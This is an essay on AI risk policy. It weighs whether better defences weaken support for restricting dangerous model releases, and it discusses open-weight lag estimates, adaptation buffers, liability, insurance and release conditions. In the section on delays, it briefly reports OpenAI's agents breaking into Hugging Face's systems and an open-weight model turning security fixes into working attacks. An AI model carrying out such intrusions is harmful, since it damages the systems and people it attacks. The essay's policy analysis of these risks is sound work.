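A similar worry arose earlier in climate policy, that sea walls or proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight might make people less willing to cut emissions. But opinions about climate are an imperfect guide to opinions about AI. Voters pay for many emission cuts through fuel and energy bills, so they have a personal reason to welcome an alternative. Restrictions on AI cost developers and their investors money first, and voters may not notice the products they would otherwise have had.

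A temporary loss of support could do more lasting damage in AI than in climate policy. A government that neglects emissions for a year can cut them faster later, although it can't easily remove what the country has already emitted. But if it lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model during that year, people will keep their copies whatever the next government decides.

Mengesha cites a different kind of climate experiment, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapse when players don't know where the dangerous threshold lies or what will happen if they cross it. This happens even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer everyone to cooperate, because each expects the others to contribute less and so contributes less too.

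These experiments studied cooperation under uncertainty, not defences, but they suggest how defences could weaken restraint between countries. Better hospitals and power grids might raise the level of AI capability that society can withstand without anyone knowing by how much. Governments would then find it harder to agree on where to stop. If so, they also have a reason to test their defences, since a measured improvement leaves less room for disagreement than a guess.

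A survey could examine voters' reactions more directly. Researchers would tell a random half of the participants about a programme that protects hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, then ask everyone whether the government should limit the release of dangerous models. If 60 percent of people supported limits without this information, the researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 55 percent. Recruiting them would be far more practical than finding 186 comparable release decisions by AI companies. However, the survey would not show whether a small change in public opinion leads to a different law.

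### Neglected defences and drastic restrictions

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan see the connection between defences and restriction from the other side. They worry about what governments will do if they *haven't* invested in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When attacks succeed, drastic controls on developers may then seem to be the only choice left. Kapoor and Narayanan call such interventions "extraordinary" to the extent that they do any of the following:

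- restrict an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has occurred;
- limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses;
- rely on emergency declarations or executive orders instead of the normal process of making laws.

They think these controls appeal to governments partly because they are easier to start than resilience measures. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and many hospitals, schools and power companies to act. An American president can act alone against AI companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act. Putting the burden on the companies that create the risk is also morally satisfying.

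In one of their historical examples, Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing with a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The normal legislative process narrowed the restriction, and the law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. An executive order issued in the week after an AI-assisted attack might not go through any such process.

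This argument is a prediction about politics, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't measure how demand for restriction changes with preparedness. They object to relying on restriction while schools and hospitals remain badly defended, partly because they doubt that it can contain dangerous capabilities for long. But they don't reject every limit on AI. They think voluntary tests before release could help if they give defenders more time, and they regard American export controls on computer chips as a modest intervention.

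Mengesha reaches a related conclusion but is more sympathetic to restriction. He thinks prevention deserves more investment, especially against risks to humanity's survival, but that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 63 percent. A society that hasn't prepared for failure has to rely more and more on prevention, which can't be enough on its own.

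Like Kapoor and Narayanan, critics who fear moral hazard expect stronger defences to reduce the demand for restriction and weaker defences to increase it. Kapoor and Narayanan would welcome the reduction because they think drastic restrictions limit freedom too much and achieve too little, while the critics fear it because they think society needs those restrictions. Evidence that voters relax behind defences would therefore support the prediction both sides share, but would not show which side is right about the policy. Mengesha agrees that neglecting defences increases reliance on prevention, but wants better defences in addition to prevention.

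Even a government that dislikes regulation may have a competitive motive to protect its hospitals from AI accidents and misuse. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country which handles such harms well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first, because it would lose less of AI's benefit to the damage. Once the hospitals are protected, the government can also use this argument to justify adopting AI faster. Whether people end up safer then depends on how accurately the government has judged its defences, as it does for a household deciding whether to build behind a levee.

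Mengesha's own proposal would make part of the trade-off explicit. A public authority would keep a register of possible AI emergencies, and laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would review the plans for gaps, and organisations with better plans could receive public computing power, government contracts or more lenient regulation. Critics of defences fear this last exchange, of lenient regulation for a good plan. The public might see only the list of emergencies, since access to the plans could be limited to the authority and the organisations concerned. The authority could also require bonds, which organisations would forfeit if the emergency came and they failed to do what they had promised.

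## Whether releases can be restricted and developers held to account

One argument for needle exchange is that people will inject drugs whatever the law says. If dangerous AI models will also spread whatever governments do, it matters less whether society's defences make a developer careless, because somebody else would have released a similar model anyway. But AI developers are much easier to find than drug users, and a government may be able to delay a capability that it can't suppress permanently.

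### The argument from unenforceability

Weinstock prefers to base harm reduction on reasonable disagreement, but he also sets out the rival argument from unenforceability. It starts from the position of somebody who would like to ban a practice:

1. It would be better if nobody did this.
2. A ban would either fail or cost too much.
3. A failed ban leads to the worst outcome, in which people carry on without any regulation.
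4. So the state should regulate the practice and reduce the harm it does.

Bans can fail because people travel to a jurisdiction that allows the practice, or because enforcement is too expensive, as in the American war on drugs, or too intrusive. Weinstock thinks the surveillance needed to stop casual drug use would make the right to privacy meaningless. For step 3, he cites the "Nordic model" of prostitution law, which may have reduced sex work in some countries but seems to have made conditions worse for the people still doing it.

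On this argument, prohibition remains the ideal, and people can reconsider it if the facts about enforcement change. Weinstock counts this against the argument, because harm reduction workers try not to judge the people they help. This is less of a problem for AI, since few people would mind judging a company that recklessly releases a dangerous model. But the argument depends on the facts about enforcement, so we have to check them separately for AI.

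### Why restrictions on AI erode

Bernardi and colleagues expect restriction to become less feasible as the number of advanced AI developers grows. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months.

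A government that tried to stop the spread completely would therefore need more and more power. Export controls on chips would not be enough, because people could still download open-weight models or pay to use the leading companies' models online. The government would have to restrict both and might end up licensing models and deciding what research companies can share. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They note that the American government once imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed back doors in it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

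In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains the erosion by costs. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, but matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Tracking how close companies are to some very advanced system is what Toner calls a *frontier target*, and a government can do it by watching the few companies that train the largest models. Preventing novices from using AI to make smallpox is a *fixed-capability target*, which gets harder to meet every year. Something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

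#### How far open-weight models lag

The speed of this erosion depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model, using an index that combines many tests. The lag was six months under a stricter standard, which required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's.

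Even the stricter figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed labs also sometimes keep their best models to themselves. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a lag of 4–7 months for hacking, down from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put the lag for hacking at 6–7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

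The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A joint British and American government assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

These estimates fit Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restriction gains months rather than years. But the estimates cover a period when the leading companies were selling most of their best models to the public. If other developers learn from those models, for example by training on their answers, withholding a model could also slow those developers down.

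### Why developers are easier to restrict than drug users

Step 2 of the unenforceability argument is much weaker for the companies that build the most capable AI. There are only a few of them, and they usually announce their releases. According to Toner, training a frontier model currently takes a world-class computing cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Such a site would be hard to hide, and an inspector could visit it without searching anybody's home. Toner thinks export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but might reduce the number of organisations able to train a frontier model.

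Other jurisdictions are a more serious problem. The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's May data came from Chinese companies, and an American law against publishing weights would not bind those companies. The United States could delay the first release of a capability that an American company developed first, but preventing a later Chinese release would require an agreement with China. Toner thinks features built into chips might eventually help verify such an agreement, but says they need much more technical work.

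Step 3 also has a counterpart in AI. If a company withdraws a model that it monitors, some customers may switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models. Restricting the monitored model could therefore do more harm than good. But this can't happen with a new capability until an open-weight model has it too.

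The argument that restrictions can't be enforced is therefore fairly strong against trying to keep a fixed capability from ever spreading, but weak against delaying its first release.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her rough examples of preparation are training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to a capability or getting better at predicting when it will arrive.

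The buffer also limits the harm from an early release. Suppose a hacking capability does 10 units of harm a month once anyone can use it, and if one company doesn't release it now, another will in four months. Over the next two years, there will be 240 units of harm if the company releases it now and 200 if it waits. The early release is therefore responsible for only 40 units, or four months' worth.

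This makes the moral-hazard objection less worrying. Suppose the company released the model early because defences had improved. If those defences cut the monthly harm by a sixth, the total over two years is still 200, so they cancel the effect of the early release. A larger cut would leave people safer, and over a longer period a smaller one would be enough to offset the early release.

But this calculation assumes that someone else would certainly have released the capability within two years. If there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody else would have, the early release adds 60 units of expected harm instead of 40. If the chance is one in two, it adds 140.

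Developers who say that somebody else will release a dangerous capability anyway may be helping to make this true. If two companies can each publish the same model this month, each can say that its own release makes no difference, even though there would be no harm if both held back. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were "happening whether I do it or not", and that it was now "pedal to the metal". Needle exchange staff can also say that drug use will continue anyway, but they are not the people who keep it going.

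#### Using the time to prepare

A delay is more useful if defenders know what is coming. Suppose they need eight months to prepare, after which the harm falls from 10 units a month to 5. As before, a rival will release the capability in four months if the company does not.

| What the company does | Harm over two years |
|---|---|
| Releases the model now | 160 |
| Waits four months without telling anyone | 140 |
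| Warns defenders, then waits four months | 120 |

The warning doubles the benefit of waiting, which is a good argument for staged access.

Four months may still be too short. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a critic's complaint that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare.

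Defenders also benefit when a capability spreads. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools anyone can download have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws. These tools are now used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. If the same happens with AI, an early release will do less harm than in the example above.

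### Releases that can't be undone

A city can close a needle exchange if it turns out to encourage drug use. The needles already in circulation will wear out, so the city can reasonably try the programme before it has all the evidence.

Some AI releases are reversible in much the same way. When a company runs a model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, the company can change the terms at any time. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list what it can do:

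- block particular users;
- limit how often people can use the model;
- remove or filter some of its abilities;
- forbid certain uses;
- shut the model down.

In one invented scenario, a company lets customers send its model many more requests per hour. This makes it practical to build AI agents on the model, and people soon use these agents to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few approved customers, such as emergency services, and spends several months adding safeguards before it raises the limit again.

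O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their proposal because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable for them. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't block them or make them delete their copies. So if a developer overestimates society's defences, it can correct the mistake with a hosted model but not with an open-weight one.

For example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new model will do 10 units of harm a month. If the company hosts the model and withdraws it after two months of harm, the expected harm is 4 units. If it publishes the weights, the expected harm over two years is 48 units. If someone else is certain to publish a similar model in four months, publishing the weights adds only 8 units, still twice as much as hosting would add.

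Withdrawing a hosted model can also disrupt customers who depend on it and cause the company to lose money, damage its reputation or fall behind its rivals. Withdrawal does not undo harm already done, such as the theft of a manufacturer's files. A company may therefore hesitate even when it knows it has made a mistake.

### Making developers pay for harm

If defences make developers less careful by reducing the harm they bear, a government could make developers pay for more of the remaining harm. In the λ model, this means raising the borne share.

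In an earlier example, a defence halved the harm from each of a company's models, but total harm tripled because the company released six models instead of one. If new liability rules had doubled the company's share of the harm at the same time, it would have borne the same amount of harm per model as before and still released only one, so total harm would have halved from 450 to 225.

Higher liability could also stop releases that do more good than harm, because a company's earnings don't include everything that other people gain from its models. And liability is useless if victims can't win their cases. For example, a manufacturer that loses its files to a phishing gang may never find out which model wrote the emails.

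#### Damages that a company can't pay

Liability works less well when a catastrophe costs more than the company has. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected cost is only $1 billion.

Because of this judgment-proof problem, moral hazard under liability is a bigger risk with defences that prevent catastrophes than with those that limit the damage. If a defence halves the damage from a catastrophe to $500 billion, such a company would still lose everything it has. Its expected cost stays at $1 billion, so liability gives it no reason to become less careful. But if a defence halves the chance of a catastrophe, the company's expected cost falls to $500 million and more releases become worthwhile.

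Friedman thinks no leading AI company could cover the cost of a large enough catastrophe. He cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. A company could be rich enough to pay for the first but not nearly rich enough to pay for the second.

Friedman proposes *shared residual liability*. If a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading companies would pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that could include their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which state funds pay claims when a member becomes insolvent.

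Suppose three equally risky companies have $100 billion each, and one of them causes $250 billion in damage. At present, the victims would recover at most $100 billion. Under Friedman's scheme, the other two companies would add $75 billion each, and the victims would recover everything.

The company that caused the damage still loses the same $100 billion, so its own incentive to be careful hasn't changed. Any extra caution has to come from its rivals, who now have a reason to watch it. Friedman suggests they might agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits, or share tools that make models safer. These agreements might need an exemption from competition law.

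Companies might take more risks if their rivals share the bill. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had run out of money. He admits that bankrupting a company might be a mistake if it was close to an important safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous competitor would buy what was left of it. The rivals could instead start paying sooner, as a loan to the responsible company. He adds that companies that cannot pay the full damages they owe already impose part of the cost of their risks on the public. Under his scheme, that cost would fall on other AI companies, which are in a better position to object.

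However, better defences could also give the rivals less reason to watch one another. If defences reduced the damage in the example from $250 billion to $150 billion, each rival would owe $25 billion instead of $75 billion. The scheme also depends on which companies the law can reach. A foreign developer that publishes its weights might contribute nothing, however much damage its model did.

### When insurers make developers more careful

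Insurance could be another way to ensure there is money for victims. It creates moral hazard too, but insurers lose money when their customers cause accidents, so they have a reason to make customers more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when this added care outweighs the moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

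In Trout's framework, insurance can help only if companies were already taking too little care. They might do so because they can't pay for all the damage they could cause, or because of competition, overconfidence or the expectation of a government bailout. A company that was already careful enough has little to learn from an insurer, so moral hazard is likely to outweigh any benefit from insurance.

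Whether insurers improve safety depends on their terms and how well they enforce them, as with cyber insurance. Some insurers have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have undercut competitors by charging too little to cover high risks, or have encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information from the courts. As insurers cover more of the loss, moral hazard gets worse unless they also do more to control it.

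Trout thinks insurance could help most with rare catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. If a product harms its buyers, other buyers go elsewhere, so the company has a reason to be careful even without insurance. But a hospital patient who has never used the company's model can't take their business elsewhere. People are also particularly bad at judging rare catastrophes.

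Trout gives several reasons to expect AI developers to take too little care, including a race for market share and the overconfidence common in a young industry. He recommends requiring them to buy insurance, but only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a *mutual*, which is owned by its customers. It would have no competitors to undercut it, and the developers who owned it would lose money if one of them was reckless. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. He doesn't expect a specialised mutual to appear unless a government requires it.

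Even with this insurer, better defences might still encourage releases. If hospitals became harder to attack, the insurer would expect fewer claims and might lower its premiums, which would make risky releases cheaper. That is appropriate if the premium reflects all the harm to other people, but a problem if it reflects only the harm that victims can recover in court. The insurer could avoid passing on the saving by making its cover depend on the model's safeguards, however well hospitals were defended.

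### Binding conditions for release

A government could also write release thresholds, such as a minimum resistance to jailbreaks, into law before it starts to improve defences. A company could not change these thresholds on its own, as it can with a voluntary framework.

Permanent conditions on release would be wasteful, since some models become safer to release as society prepares for them. The law could let the government relax a condition after a public review if tests showed that the new defences worked. The review should include the least prepared places that the model would reach. Developers could then benefit from better defences without deciding for themselves how much those defences were worth.

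Regulators also have to choose what to measure. Friedman warns that a rule for models above a certain size can quickly go out of date, because newer designs reach dangerous capabilities at smaller sizes. A test of what a model can do would last longer, though regulators would still need to update it. They could also set stricter conditions for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't recall released weights.

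A waiting period would be simpler. The law could require a developer to give defenders access to a dangerous new capability several months before releasing it to the public. This would provide part of Toner's adaptation buffer without requiring the government to suppress the capability forever. It would also partly meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand that supporters of restriction say where they would stop.

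People will disagree about how long the wait should be. Weinstock's preferred version of harm reduction helps here, because he thinks no single metric can determine which policy minimises harm. He wants citizens and their representatives to compromise on a mix of policies that addresses the different harms they worry about. For instance, a legislature could accept a longer wait for open weights in return for giving independent researchers earlier access.

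The White House's framework for reviewing AI models, as The Next Web described it in 2026, was much weaker than this. It covered hacking risks in certain closed models, but it was voluntary and reportedly left out open-source models, which are the hardest to withdraw. Kapoor and Narayanan had not seen concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, measures they say both sides of the debate support. Friedman's shared liability and Trout's compulsory insurance would both require legislation.
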